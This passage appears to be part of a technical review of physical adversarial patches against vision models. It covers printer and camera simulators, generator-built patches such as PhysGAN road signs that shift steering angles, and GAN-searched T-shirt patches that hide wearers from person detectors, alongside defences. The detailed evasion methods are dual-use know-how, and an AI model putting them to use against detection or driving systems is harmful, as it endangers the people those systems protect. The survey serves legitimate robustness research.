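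In simulation, the detector found 26% of people when Thys and colleagues applied their best patch, compared with 87% when they applied a patch of random noise. They filmed a printed version, which seemed to work well, but they give no success rate. They did not test the patch without the penalties, so their results do not show how much the penalties helped.

Neither penalty accounts for lighting or the camera's processing. During training, the victim model still receives the digital colours, even though the camera will record different ones. The set $C$ lists the printable colours, but not which of them the printer will produce for a given input value. Total variation penalises an edge equally whether the camera is one metre away or twenty. In a generator, the two penalties also add gradients that may conflict with the attack loss.

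A simple simulation can correct some of this. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that printed patches were darker than the digital originals by an average of 30 brightness levels. The researchers therefore blurred the patch slightly and subtracted 30 from every colour channel during optimisation. They show one patch that worked digitally but failed when printed, and another, optimised with this simulation, that worked in both forms. However, real printers alter different colours differently, which a constant shift cannot reproduce.

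### D2P: learning what a printer and camera do

A neural network can learn from examples a more complicated change between a digital image and a photograph of its print. Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, printed 200 ImageNet photographs on a Canon inkjet printer and photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s. Their method, D2P ("digital-to-physical"), trains an image-to-image network on these pairs to turn a digital picture into its photographed version.

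They compared two GANs, pix2pix and CycleGAN. Pix2pix needs pairs of images that match pixel by pixel, because part of its loss is the direct difference between its output and the real photograph. CycleGAN does not need matching pairs. It trains a second network to convert photographs back into digital images, and requires that an image converted in both directions stay close to the original. This makes it less sensitive to small misalignments between a picture and its photograph.

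D2P uses a learned network to convert the clean image into a simulated photograph, then uses EoT to find adversarial noise for that photograph. It prints the sum of the two. Because D2P does not optimise the noise through the network, the optimisation does not account for how the printer would change the noise.

An image should lose most of its detail the first time it is printed and photographed, so starting from a simulated photograph, which has already lost that detail, should reduce the damage. Jan and colleagues tested this by sending 30 images through the printer and camera four times. Structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42, so the first round did the most damage. Mean squared error supports the idea less clearly, because the second and third rounds each added about four fifths as much error as the first.

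The main test used 102 new images. The aim was to make a classifier assign each image to the class it had originally rated least likely, with the same noise limit for every method. The table shows how often the classifier ranked this target class first after the researchers printed the images and photographed them from the front.

| Method | Target class ranked first |
|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0% |
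| RP2 | 55% |
| EoT | 78% |
| D2P with CycleGAN | 85% |
| D2P with pix2pix | 91% |
| Same procedure, starting from a real photograph | 84% |

The last row casts doubt on whether faithful simulation explains the gain. A real photograph of the print, which is a perfect simulation, did slightly worse than either network. CycleGAN's images also resembled real photographs more closely than pix2pix's did, but gave weaker attacks. Jan and colleagues suggest that the networks remove features of the original object, which makes the image easier to misclassify. The noise limit also applied only to changes from the simulated photograph, so the printed image could differ more from the original than with EoT.

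D2P kept its advantage at other viewing angles, although the simulator was trained only on frontal photographs. At 45 degrees, D2P succeeded in 62% of cases and EoT in 33%. D2P also worked on devices that were not in the training data, reaching 90% with a Motorola phone, compared with 68% for EoT, and 97% with a Xerox laser printer, compared with 91%. The Xerox has a higher resolution than the Canon, and the researchers think the simulator overestimated the loss of detail, so this test is little evidence of how D2P would perform on a worse printer.

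### CAP: training against the worst camera settings

Jan and colleagues treated the printer and camera as a single step. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) imitates only the camera's image signal processor (ISP). Its proxy for the ISP is a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the compressed middle. The network learns to produce the same picture as the ISP from the same raw sensor data. Unlike the ISP, the network is differentiable, so an attack gradient can pass through it.

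Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, used a similar proxy to make one patch, the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP), work with many cameras. They trained the proxy, a U-Net, on 2,270 image pairs from a software ISP, not on pictures from the cameras they later tested. Its six additional inputs control colour, tone and noise removal, and changing them lets one network imitate many cameras.

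The training is a contest between the patch $P$ and the camera settings $\Theta$:

$$\max_P\;\min_\Theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x \oplus f(P;\Theta)),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the U-Net, whose weights stay fixed, $x$ is a picture of a person, $y$ is the correct detection, and $F$ is the detector. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the detector gets worse, the reverse of the earlier convention. The program takes 20 steps that change the patch to raise the loss, then 20 that change the camera settings to lower it, and repeats. The patch therefore has to work under the settings that weaken it most. A non-printability score accounts for the printing step.

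Wei and colleagues photographed a person holding each printed patch with two ordinary cameras and four phones, 20 times per device. CAP hid the person from YOLOv5 in 90% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the device. The success rate of the patch by Thys and colleagues ranged from 0% on an iPhone to 35% on a Canon.

| Training method | Average success over six devices | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No camera simulation | 70.0% | 55% to 85% |
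| Simulation with random settings | 68.3% | 50% to 80% |
| Simulation with the worst settings (CAP) | 95.8% | 90% to 100% |

Adding the simulator with random settings therefore made no clear difference in the physical test, where the gain came from searching for the worst settings. In a digital test, adding it did lower average precision, from 52.8% to 45.5%, and the full method reached 37.7%. The version without a simulator already did far better than Thys and colleagues' patch, so most of CAP's lead over that patch must have a cause other than the simulator.

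Wei and colleagues also found that adversarial training stopped CAP but compressing the images did not. A detector trained on CAP patches resisted them in every physical test picture, and its accuracy without an attack fell by less than one percentage point. The simulator does not cover exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity, which Wei and colleagues say are hard to include in a differentiable model.

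### Fifteen parameters instead of a network

Cheng and colleagues found that a small physical model can be more accurate than a neural network when there are few photographs to learn from. They wanted patches to work on pedestrians up to about 40 metres away. Earlier methods simulated distance by shrinking the patch. Cheng and colleagues' simulator also models haze, blur from the filter and sensor, and the camera's colour and sharpening effects. It has only 15 adjustable parameters, which they fitted by photographing 45 printed images at seven distances over five days.

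On nine other images, the simulator's error stayed near 0.11 at all distances. The researchers also trained seven neural networks, one for each distance, whose error was about the same close up but rose to 0.16 far away. In physical tests against YOLOv5, the average success rate was 22% without the simulator and 65% with it. A change to the training schedule, which kept the coarse shapes for long distances and the fine texture for short ones, raised the rate to 74%. With two phones of other brands, the final patch still reached 68% and 72%.

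They also tested whether stronger random variation could replace the simulator. Multiplying the random changes in colour and noise by three and by ten lowered the success rate from 22% to 10% and 8%, respectively. A pattern of random coloured blocks reached 5%. The wider variation therefore did not make up for the missing haze and blur.

### Two learned simulators inside EoT

Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, trained pix2pix and CycleGAN to imitate one Kyocera printer and one Kyocera scanner, using nearly 5,000 small squares cut from 100 face images. Unlike Jan and colleagues, they included the trained networks among the random transformations of EoT, so the noise itself passes through the simulator and the attack gradient passes back through it.

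The simulators were also difficult to train. After about 200 passes through the data, CycleGAN's output developed colour shifts and speckles. The researchers stabilised it by mixing stored earlier outputs into the training, gradually lowering the learning rate, and stopping when image quality no longer improved.

Their first victim model identifies which printer produced a document from the fine traces that each printer leaves, so printing an altered document on the same printer adds back the traces that the attack had removed. EoT alone misled the model for 25% of 20 documents, compared with 70% with the simulators. With a second optimisation method, the rates were 20% without the simulators and 65% with them. The second victim was a licence-plate detector. The researchers printed the altered pictures, laid them flat on a table and photographed them with a phone. Of the 19 pictures that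 had worked digitally, 11 still misled the detector with EoT alone and 14 with the CycleGAN simulator.

The comparison favours the simulators because the attacks that used them were allowed to change each pixel more. The limit was about 2.7 times as high in the printer experiment and three times as high for the licence plates. In the printer experiment, the altered images were also much noisier with the simulators, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 25% to 70% comes from simulation and how much from stronger noise. For the licence plates, the noise was only slightly stronger, but the results differ by only three pictures.

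### Faithful simulation against random variation

Athalye and colleagues concede that EoT cannot reproduce the true range of physical conditions without a perfect model of the physics. But it requires no data from a particular device and can cover many devices at once. The gradient from a small batch gets noisier as the random draws vary more, though.

A learned simulator can capture changes that random draws miss, such as a printer altering one colour more than another, but it models only the devices behind its training data. So far, the patterns have held up fairly well on other devices. D2P was almost as effective on a second phone, and the licence-plate attack used a phone although its simulator was trained with a scanner. These were similar consumer devices, mostly in good indoor light, so larger changes could still cause failures.

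An optimiser can also exploit a simulator's errors. Suppose pattern A would mislead the victim 80% of the time after real printing and pattern B 30%, but the simulator predicts 70% for A and 90% for B. The optimiser will choose B. Such errors are more likely for patterns unlike the training images, and adversarial noise looks very unlike the faces that Purnekar and colleagues used. They do not report how often a pattern worked in simulation but failed on paper. D2P largely avoids this risk because its noise never passes through the simulator, but for the same reason it cannot adapt the noise to the printer.

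Xu and colleagues used the real devices during optimisation, which eliminates the simulator's errors. However, the resulting patterns worked poorly in digital form, which shows that a pattern can depend closely on the process used to optimise it.

None of the four studies with a fitted or learned simulator trained a network to output attack patterns. D2P and the print-and-scan study use GAN generators, but these output simulated photographs or scans.

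| Work | What the simulator covers | Does the attack gradient pass through it? | How the pattern arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan and colleagues | printer and camera | no | optimised for each image |
| Wei and colleagues | camera processing | yes | one patch, optimised directly |
| Cheng and colleagues | air, lens, sensor, camera effects | yes | one patch, optimised directly |
| Purnekar and colleagues | printer and scanner | yes | optimised for each image |
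| Sharif and colleagues | no learned simulator | – | trained generator |

Researchers could also place a differentiable simulator between a conditional generator and its victim model. They would then need to print pictures only once, to train the simulator, rather than at every optimisation step.

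## 2019 to 2021: generators that take the scene as input

The generator behind Sharif and colleagues' printed glasses received only a random vector. Between 2019 and 2021, other groups gave their generators more information. PhysGAN generates a roadside sign from a video of the road, and Generative Dynamic Patch Attack (GDPA) generates a patch and its position from a single picture. Vax-a-Net, which appeared between the two, takes only a class label and a random vector, but its training includes random changes of position, angle and size, which the other two lack.

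### PhysGAN: one sign for many frames

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) attacks steering models, which are networks that predict a steering angle from dashboard camera images. Because these models output an angle rather than a class, the attack tries to push the predicted angle as far as possible from the correct one. It replaces a roadside advertisement or traffic sign with an altered version that should look almost the same.

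As the car approaches, the sign grows in the picture, changes shape and appears against a different background. A printed sign cannot change with the view, so one pattern has to work in all the frames. Kong and colleagues call this the one-to-many challenge, and their goal is to maximize the steering error summed over the frames. Suppose sign A shifts the angle by 15 degrees in one frame out of 20 and has no effect in the others, while sign B shifts it by 3 degrees in every frame. The sums are 15 and 60 degrees, so B is better. If the errors are squared before they are added, the sums are 225 and 180, so A is better. PhysGAN's loss can use either measure.

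PhysGAN adds an encoder to the generator, discriminator and victim model. The encoder consists of the victim's own convolutional layers, which extract visual features. It takes a clip of 20 frames, stacked into one block of numbers, and outputs the latent vector from which the generator produces the sign. The steering models in the study, Nvidia's Dave-2 and two called Cg23 and Rambo, originally took one picture at a time. Kong and colleagues rebuilt them to accept 20 frames and trained them on such clips, so the victims in the tests are modified versions of the published models.

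To compute the attack loss, the program has to insert the flat, rectangular sign into every frame, where the original sign appears as an irregular four-sided shape. It uses perspective mapping, which sends a point $(u,v)$ on the sign to the point

$$\left(\frac{a_1u+a_2v+a_3}{a_7u+a_8v+1},\;\frac{a_4u+a_5v+a_6}{a_7u+a_8v+1}\right)$$

in the frame. The mapping has eight unknown numbers, and each corner of the original sign gives two equations, so the four corners determine it completely. The program computes a new mapping for every frame. During backpropagation, each pixel of the sign collects gradients from all the places where it appears in the clip.

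Up to notation, the attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = b\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{b}\,\ell\big(f(X),\,f(X')\big)\right)$$

where $X$ is the original clip, $X'$ the clip with the generated sign, $f$ the steering model, and $\ell$ an error measure such as the mean squared error. The constant $b$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the error grows. Suppose the generated sign changes the angle by the same amount $d$ in every frame, so that $\ell = d^2$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ then has size $2d\,e^{-d^2/b}$. With $b = 50$, this is about 2.0 for a change of 1 degree, 6.1 for 5 degrees and 0.3 for 15 degrees. If the program simply maximised $d^2$, the gradient would keep growing and reach 30 at 15 degrees. The exponential therefore weakens the attack gradient once the steering error is large, which gives the discriminator more influence over the sign's appearance.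 Dunn and colleagues' function $s$ has the same effect for classifiers.

Training alternates between the two networks, as in Sharif and colleagues' method. In each iteration, the program generates a sign and updates the discriminator while the generator stays fixed. It then generates the sign again and updates the generator twice, once with the GAN loss and once with the attack loss. If the steps are small, these two updates have nearly the same effect as one update with the summed gradient, so separating them does not remove the conflict between the losses that Dunn and colleagues measured. PhysGAN's discriminator is also unusual because its training compares the generated sign only with the original sign, whereas Sharif and colleagues' discriminator learned from thousands of different eyeglass frames. It therefore works more like a learned measure of the difference between two images than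 a test of whether a sign looks real in general.

The physical variation in PhysGAN's training comes from the recorded clip, in which distance and angle change as the car moves. The training algorithm adds no random transformations and does not model a printer.

### Seven recorded scenes and a printed sign

For the digital tests, Kong and colleagues took seven 20-frame scenes from three driving datasets, four on straight roads and three on curves. They chose scenes in which the whole sign is visible in the first frame and part of it has left the picture by the last. The sign covers about 0.4% to 8% of the frame. PhysGAN shifted the steering angle by up to 21.85 degrees in these scenes.

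Kong and colleagues printed the generated signs, pasted them over a roadside object, drove past and ran the steering models on the recorded video. They also tested the signs in online driving trials meant to imitate a self-driving car. For Dave-2, the mean squared error in the drive-by tests was 73.94 with PhysGAN's sign and 23.48 with a sign made by RP2, the method behind the stop-sign stickers. If the angles are in degrees, taking square roots gives typical errors of about 8.6 and 4.8 degrees. Kong and colleagues report that PhysGAN shifted the average steering angle by up to 19.17 degrees in the physical world. An average error cannot exceed the root of the mean squared error, so this larger number must come from another model, another trial or the worst moments of a drive.

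The comparison with RP2 suggests that PhysGAN's signs work better on steering models, but it does not show which difference between the methods is responsible. Eykholt and colleagues designed RP2 for classifiers, and PhysGAN also differs from it in its loss, its use of video and its generator.

An earlier version of the paper, which calls the method FragGAN, avoids the one-to-many challenge. In its digital tests, the program generated a separate pattern for every frame. In its physical tests, the researchers photographed two printed advertisements from a fixed distance, and the prints changed the steering angle by 13.2 and 19.8 degrees. The drive-by tests in the final version are an advance because a single print had to work from changing distances.

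### Does the encoder matter?

Kong and colleagues write that the attack would become dramatically weaker without the encoder, because the steering model's prediction depends on the whole frame, not just the sign. They report no experiment that removes only the encoder. Their reasoning is also incomplete. Computing the attack loss already involves running the steering model on whole frames, so the background affects the generator's gradient even if the generator never receives an image of it. RP2 and EoT account for the background this way without an encoder.

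The earlier version comes closest to such a test. It restricts AdvGAN, which normally alters the whole image, to the area of the sign. The restricted AdvGAN hardly changed the steering angle, while FragGAN clearly did. The paper credits the difference to FragGAN's use of the whole frame, but the two methods differ in more than their input, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect. Both methods were weak in the same comparison on image classifiers. FragGAN misled the classifier on 8.7% to 12.2% of the pictures, depending on the class, and the restricted AdvGAN on 5.5% to 9.7%. For the 104 cat pictures, the gap is one picture.

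It is equally uncertain whether PhysGAN's generator adapts to its input. Kong and colleagues report no test of one trained generator on several scenes, and the training algorithm is written in terms of a single clip and a single original sign. If the clip stays the same throughout training, the encoder outputs the same vector in every iteration, and the generator only has to learn one picture, which need not depend on the input. Training would then amount to optimising a static patch indirectly, and the results could not reveal mode collapse, because there would be no second scene for which the output should differ.

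### Vax-a-Net: a generator as a tool for defence

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of new attacks, because a model trained on a fixed collection of patches could learn to resist only those patches. According to *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020), existing methods needed several minutes to optimise one patch that works at any position in many pictures. At three minutes per patch, a program would produce 20 patches an hour, while ImageNet has 1.2 million training pictures.

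Gittings and colleagues therefore trained a generator that outputs a patch in less than a second. Its input consists of a random vector $z$ and a label $c$ for the wrong class that the patch should produce, and its output is an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The program cuts this image into a circle, turns it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the picture and places it anywhere in the picture. All of these changes are random and differentiable, so the training amounts to EoT with a generator in place of a single pattern. The generator's loss is

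$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f(A(G(z,c),x,l,t)),\,c\big)\big]$$

where $A$ inserts the patch into the picture $x$ at location $l$ with transformation $t$, and $f$ is the classifier. The cross-entropy $J$ is small when the classifier gives class $c$ a high probability.

Gittings and colleagues describe the method as a GAN, but a classifier replaces the discriminator that would normally check for realism. The loss has no term for natural appearance, so there is no conflict between attack and realism. The patches look like abstract versions of the target object in striking colours.

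Training begins with 500 epochs in which the classifier stays frozen and only the generator learns. By the end of this stage, about 80% of its patches succeed on the training pictures. The program then updates the generator and the classifier in turn for every batch. The classifier's learning rate is 5,000 times smaller than the generator's, so the victim changes slowly while the generator follows it. The classifier's loss has three parts:

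$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(\hat{x}),y) + J(f(x),y) + 2\,J(f(w),c)\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the picture with the patch, $x$ the same picture without it, $y$ its correct class, and $w$ an ordinary picture of the class $c$ that the patch imitates. The first term rewards correct answers despite a patch, and the second preserves accuracy on clean pictures. The third prevents the classifier from resisting wallaby patches, for example, by never outputting "wallaby", which would also make it fail on pictures of wallabies.

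Once the classifier starts to change, the generator's success rate falls and stays low. This is the intended result, though it would be a failure in an ordinary GAN. The goal here is to train the classifier, and the generator only has to find useful attacks along the way. The alternating stage therefore gives little evidence about whether a patch generator can keep up with a changing classifier. The stage with a frozen classifier is more informative because it shows that one network can learn effective patches for several classes under random position, size and rotation.

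### How well the defence worked

Gittings and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers against two slow patch methods not used in training. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier still recognised when a patch made with Brown and colleagues' method covered 10% or 25% of the picture.

| Classifier | No defence, 10% / 25% | Defended, patch made for the original classifier | Defended, patch made for the defended classifier |
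|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.1% / 0.6% | 64.2% / 49.5% | 41.0% / 14.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.8% / 1.4% | 68.4% / 54.1% | 51.3% / 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.3% / 2.3% | 75.0% / 64.2% | 60.7% / 35.0% |

The last column is the stricter test, because the attacker optimises the patch against the defended weights. Much of the protection then disappears, especially for large patches. The classifiers often gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's target. With patches covering 10% of the picture, VGG-19 output the attacker's class for 5.3% of the pictures after the defence, compared with 91.0% before. With patches covering 25%, the rate was still 38.5%.

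Two earlier defences, which try to find patches and remove or smooth them out before classification, did worse than Vax-a-Net in most comparisons. VGG-19 recognised 23.2% of the pictures with smaller patches under one defence and 12.0% under the other, even though the attacker had optimised these patches only against the undefended classifier. Both defences also lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 69.2% to below 50%, while Vax-a-Net preserved it. On pictures from the ten classes that the patches imitated, Vax-a-Net raised accuracy from 61.6% to 90.8%, probably because the third term of its loss gave these classes extra training.

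The training attacks came from the generator and the test attacks came from slow optimisation, so the results support the idea that a fast generator can replace the inner search of adversarial training. The evidence is limited, though, because the test patches aimed at the same ten classes that the generator had covered in training. Gittings and colleagues also trained versions with between 1 and 50 classes. As the number of classes grew, the share of correctly recognised pictures stayed about the same, while the share assigned to the attacker's class mostly rose slightly.

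In a physical test, Gittings and colleagues placed a patch on or next to objects from 47 classes and took 126 photographs with a phone. The original VGG classifier classified 84 photographs as "potpie", the attacker's target, and 9 correctly. The defended classifier classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. Gittings and colleagues report attack success rates of 90.3% and 6.6%, but these exclude photographs classified as anything else. Across all 126 photographs, the rates are 67% and 4%. The patch was made with Brown and colleagues' method, so the test is evidence about the defended classifier in the physical world, but not about whether the generator's own patches survive printing.

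### GDPA: choosing the pattern and the place together

A patch over a person's eyes may mislead a face-recognition model even if the same patch on the background would not, but most earlier methods fixed the patch's position or chose it at random. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) trained one network to produce both the pattern and the position for each picture.

The generator has a shared encoder $G_E$ and two output heads. The location head $G_L$ outputs two coordinates, and the pattern head $G_P$ outputs the pixels of the patch:

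$$l_x,\,l_y = \tanh\!\big(G_L(G_E(x))/\beta\big), \qquad \mathrm{pattern} = 0.5\,\tanh\!\big(G_P(G_E(x))\big) + 0.5$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This keeps the patch inside the picture and, after rescaling, the colours between 0 and 1. The program then builds a canvas $p$ with the pattern at the chosen place and a mask $m$ that marks the same area, and combines them with the picture:

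$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Where the mask is 1, the patch replaces the picture completely. Lower values make it partly transparent. On faces, patches that covered at least 5% of the picture were almost as effective with a mask value of 0.6 as when fully opaque.

Rounding the coordinates to whole pixels would block the gradient to the location head. Li and Ji avoid this with differentiable placement, a technique from earlier work on spatial transformer networks that allows fractions of a pixel and blends neighbouring values. For example, if a single white pixel with value 1 on a black canvas moves 0.3 pixels to the right, its old place gets the value 0.7 and the next place gets 0.3. At 0.31 pixels, the values are 0.69 and 0.31. Because the picture changes smoothly with the position, the gradient shows whether a small move to the right would strengthen the attack. However, the gradient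 reflects only the effect of small moves, so it may not lead to the best place if that is at the other end of the picture.

### The slope setting

A bad value of the constant $\beta$ in the location formula ruined the training. Suppose the location head outputs 600. With $\beta = 100$, the coordinate is $\tanh(6)$, which is almost exactly 1, so the patch sits at the edge of the picture. It gets stuck there because the slope of tanh is nearly zero, and the gradient with respect to the coordinate is multiplied by a factor of only about $2.5\times10^{-7}$ before it reaches the location head. With $\beta = 3000$, the coordinate is $\tanh(0.2)$, or about 0.2, and this factor is roughly 1,300 times larger.

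Li and Ji tested six values on photographs of ten people from VGGFace, a face dataset, with patches that covered 5% of each picture.

| Value of $\beta$ | ASR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6% |
| 500 | 20.8% |
| 1000 | 88.2% |
| 3000 | 88.4% |
| 5000 | 88.1% |
| 7000 | 87.9% |

With values of 100 and 500, the patches ended up in the corners. Values from 1000 upwards all worked almost equally well, so 3000 is more a safe choice than a finely tuned one. The location head may produce such large numbers because of the high initial learning rate of 0.1 for this dataset.

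The results for the largest values of $\beta$ also cast some doubt on the benefit of choosing a position for every picture. With $\beta$ at 5000 or 7000, most patches stayed near the centre, and the attack lost at most half a percentage point. With patches of 2%, the full method reached an ASR of 76.4%, compared with 58.8% for random positions. Li and Ji also tried 25 fixed positions, and the best one, around the eyes, reached 73.9%. Most of the gain over random positions therefore comes from finding a good region for faces in general. Adapting the position to each face adds 2.5 points, or about 12 of the 470 test pictures. Adaptation may help less on VGGFace than on other datasets because cropped portraits have eyes and mouths in similar places. On ImageNet, where objects vary more, learned positions raised the ASR with 1% patches from 91.6% to 96.3%, but Li and Ji did not compare them with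 the best fixed position.

### Why a smaller output helps

Li and Ji also tested a simpler version in which the pattern head generates the entire canvas $p$ and the mask determines which part is visible. This was much weaker than generating a small pattern, with ASR falling from 46.3% to 24.9% on VGGFace, from 96.3% to 63.8% on ImageNet, and from 87.9% to 69.7% on traffic signs.

They conjecture that the larger space is harder to optimise. The VGGFace figure matches the setting with patches of 23 by 23 pixels, each with 1,587 colour values. A full canvas of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, about 95 times as many. The pattern head is a single fully connected layer, so it also needs about 95 times as many weights.

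Size may not be the whole explanation. With a full canvas, only the pixels under the mask affect the victim model, so about 99% of the output gets no gradient for a given picture. If the location head then moves the patch, it uncovers pixels that have had little or no training. A small pattern moves as a whole, so its pixels stay trained. Another of Li and Ji's experiments fits this explanation. Their generator faintly altered the whole picture, so every output pixel mattered every time. On VGGFace, with a limit of 8 brightness levels, it misled the classifier in 91.9% of cases, slightly more than the 90.7% for PGD. A large output is evidently not an obstacle in itself, but the two experiments are not directly comparable, because misleading a classifier through the whole picture is easier than with a small patch.

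### Speed and adversarial training with GDPA

GDPA took 2.76 seconds for the 470 test faces, or about 6 milliseconds per picture. PGD with 50 steps took 108 seconds. Rectangular Occlusion Attack (ROA) took 129 or 249 seconds, depending on how thoroughly it searched for a position with a plain grey rectangle before optimising the pattern there. GDPA's time does not include training the generator.

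GDPA was also at least as effective as the slower methods in most settings. With 1% patches on VGGFace, it reached 46.3%, compared with 38.3% for the thorough version of ROA. With 10% patches, the methods were about equal, at over 99%. Li and Ji limited ROA to 50 optimisation steps, so a longer search might have matched GDPA on small patches.

For adversarial training, they started from a trained generator and an ordinary classifier and updated the two in turn, much as in Vax-a-Net. The table shows accuracy under the strongest version of each of three attacks not used in training: coloured eyeglass frames on faces, stickers on traffic signs, and, on ImageNet, 5% patches from LAVAN, an earlier optimisation method.

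| Training | Eyeglasses | Stickers | ImageNet patches | ImageNet without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 76.6% |
| With PGD | 36.6% | 42.5% | 12.0% | 62.4% |
| With ROA (thorough search) | 85.9% | 90.8% | 50.6% | 62.0% |
| With GDPA | 94.9% | 94.6% | 53.2% | 62.2% |

Training with PGD alterations of the whole picture gave only modest protection against patches, and training with GDPA gave the most. GDPA's advantage over ROA is clear on faces and small on ImageNet. All three kinds of adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by about 14 points, a drop that Vax-a-Net avoided. One possible reason is that Vax-a-Net's training loss includes clean pictures, while GDPA's includes only pictures with patches. Another is that Li and Ji trained on just 10,000 ImageNet pictures, whereas Gittings and colleagues used the full training set.

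More surprisingly, the face classifier trained on GDPA patches kept an accuracy of 94.6% when Li and Ji attacked it using PGD with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The one trained on PGD examples kept 96.1%, and the ones trained with ROA fell to 0%. Li and Ji suggest that the patches, which cover different regions during training, together resemble an alteration of the whole picture. But the attack may have been weak. Li and Ji give a step size of 20, and if it is on the same scale as the limit, every step puts each pixel at one end of its allowed range or the other, which makes the search crude. All the attacks in their robustness tests also rely on the classifier's gradients, and a classifier can resist such attacks because its gradients have become uninformative. An attack that needs no gradients would help to rule this out.

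### Input, physical variation and printing

GDPA comes closest to a scene-conditioned patch because its generator takes each new image as input and can adapt the patch to it. On faces, its patches resemble eyes, noses and mouths and land near the corresponding features. But all the tests were digital. Training includes no random rotation, lighting changes or camera noise, and the program places every patch at the exact position the location head outputs, which nobody could do with a real sticker. Hu and colleagues report that the generator partly collapsed even without such disturbances, and they later raised its attack success rate by retraining it with a reconstruction task.

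| | Kong and colleagues | Gittings and colleagues | Li and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the generator | features of a 20-frame video | target class and random vector | the picture under attack |
| Output | one sign for all frames | a round patch | a patch and its position |
| Physical variation in training | recorded changes of distance and angle | random position, size and rotation | none |
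| Printed patterns | signs from the generator | one patch from another method | none |

The inputs also differ in how much the loss forces the generator to use them. Vax-a-Net's generator has to use the class label, because a patch that makes the classifier output "wallaby" gives a high loss when the label is "potpie". The loss does not force a generator to use a picture of the scene in the same way. If one patch misleads the victim in most scenes, a generator can reach a low loss by producing that patch every time, and adapting the patch to each scene lowers the loss only a little further. In GDPA, for example, learned positions were only slightly better than the best fixed position. Vax-a-Net's success under random transformations is therefore weak evidence that a generator would also learn to use a scene under the same conditions.

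Kong and colleagues gave their generator the scene as input and printed the resulting sign, but they did not train with random physical variation. Gittings and colleagues included that variation but did not use the scene as input. Li and Ji used the scene, without random variation or a printed test. None of the three studies trained a generator on many scenes under random physical variation and then tested the generator's own patterns in front of a camera.

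## 2021 to 2026: searching inside a pretrained generator instead of training one

Dunn and colleagues found that about 100 training steps with an attack loss could ruin much of the image quality of the pretrained BigGAN generator. Since 2021, several groups have avoided this by leaving the generator's weights alone. They take a network that has already learned to produce natural images, freeze it, and search among its possible outputs for one that misleads the victim model:

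$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \oplus_t G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Only the latent vector $z$ changes. Song and colleagues had already searched a frozen GAN this way in 2018, but for digital images.

Freezing the generator removes the instabilities of training it. There is no discriminator to oscillate against, and the attack gradient cannot damage the weights or make the generator collapse to one output. However, the search can still fail. The latent vector can drift to values that the generator never received during training, where the output no longer looks natural. If training left the generator with little variety, the search is also limited to a narrow range of outputs.

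The search usually produces a static patch, because it averages the loss over hundreds of pictures and ends with a single vector. A scene-conditioned patch would require either a new search for every scene, which is slow, or a second network that outputs a suitable vector for each scene.

### Naturalistic patches from BigGAN and StyleGAN2

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), Hu, Kung and colleagues used a frozen GAN to make T-shirt patches that hide the wearer from a detector. Their main generator was BigGAN, which takes 120 random numbers and a class label, here usually "dog", and outputs a 128-by-128-pixel image. They also tried StyleGAN2, trained on anime faces.

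The search starts from a random latent vector. In each iteration, the generator turns the vector into a patch, and the program pastes the patch onto the clothes of the people in a batch of photographs. The loss is the detector's highest confidence that a photograph contains a person, averaged over the batch, plus a small total variation term. The program backpropagates this loss through the frozen generator and moves the latent vector a small step.

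After each step, it clips every number in the vector to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. With $\tau = 1.5$, for example, a step to $(1.9,\,-0.7)$ becomes $(1.5,\,-0.7)$. BigGAN learned from vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so vectors close to zero usually give realistic pictures. A larger $\tau$ allows stronger but less realistic patches. The study's default of 50 is a loose limit, since 99.7% of the numbers in that distribution lie between −3 and 3.

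The digital tests used 288 photographs from INRIA, a collection of pedestrian pictures. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over object classes, although people were the only class here. The detector's output on the unpatched photographs counted as correct, so mAP without a patch was 100%. A dog patch optimised for YOLOv4-tiny lowered that detector's mAP to 8.7%, while a random pattern lowered it only to 75.7%. The lowest mAP for Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, was 42.5%.

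The choice of generator and class made a large difference. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP was 25.2% with a peacock instead of a dog, and between 34% and 40% with anime faces from StyleGAN2.

For the physical test, Hu, Kung and colleagues printed the dog patch on a shirt, 40 by 30 cm. They filmed the wearer next to someone in an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. The detector found the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It found the wearer of the patch in 24% of frames in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% outdoors. These results come from one patch and the detector it was optimised for.

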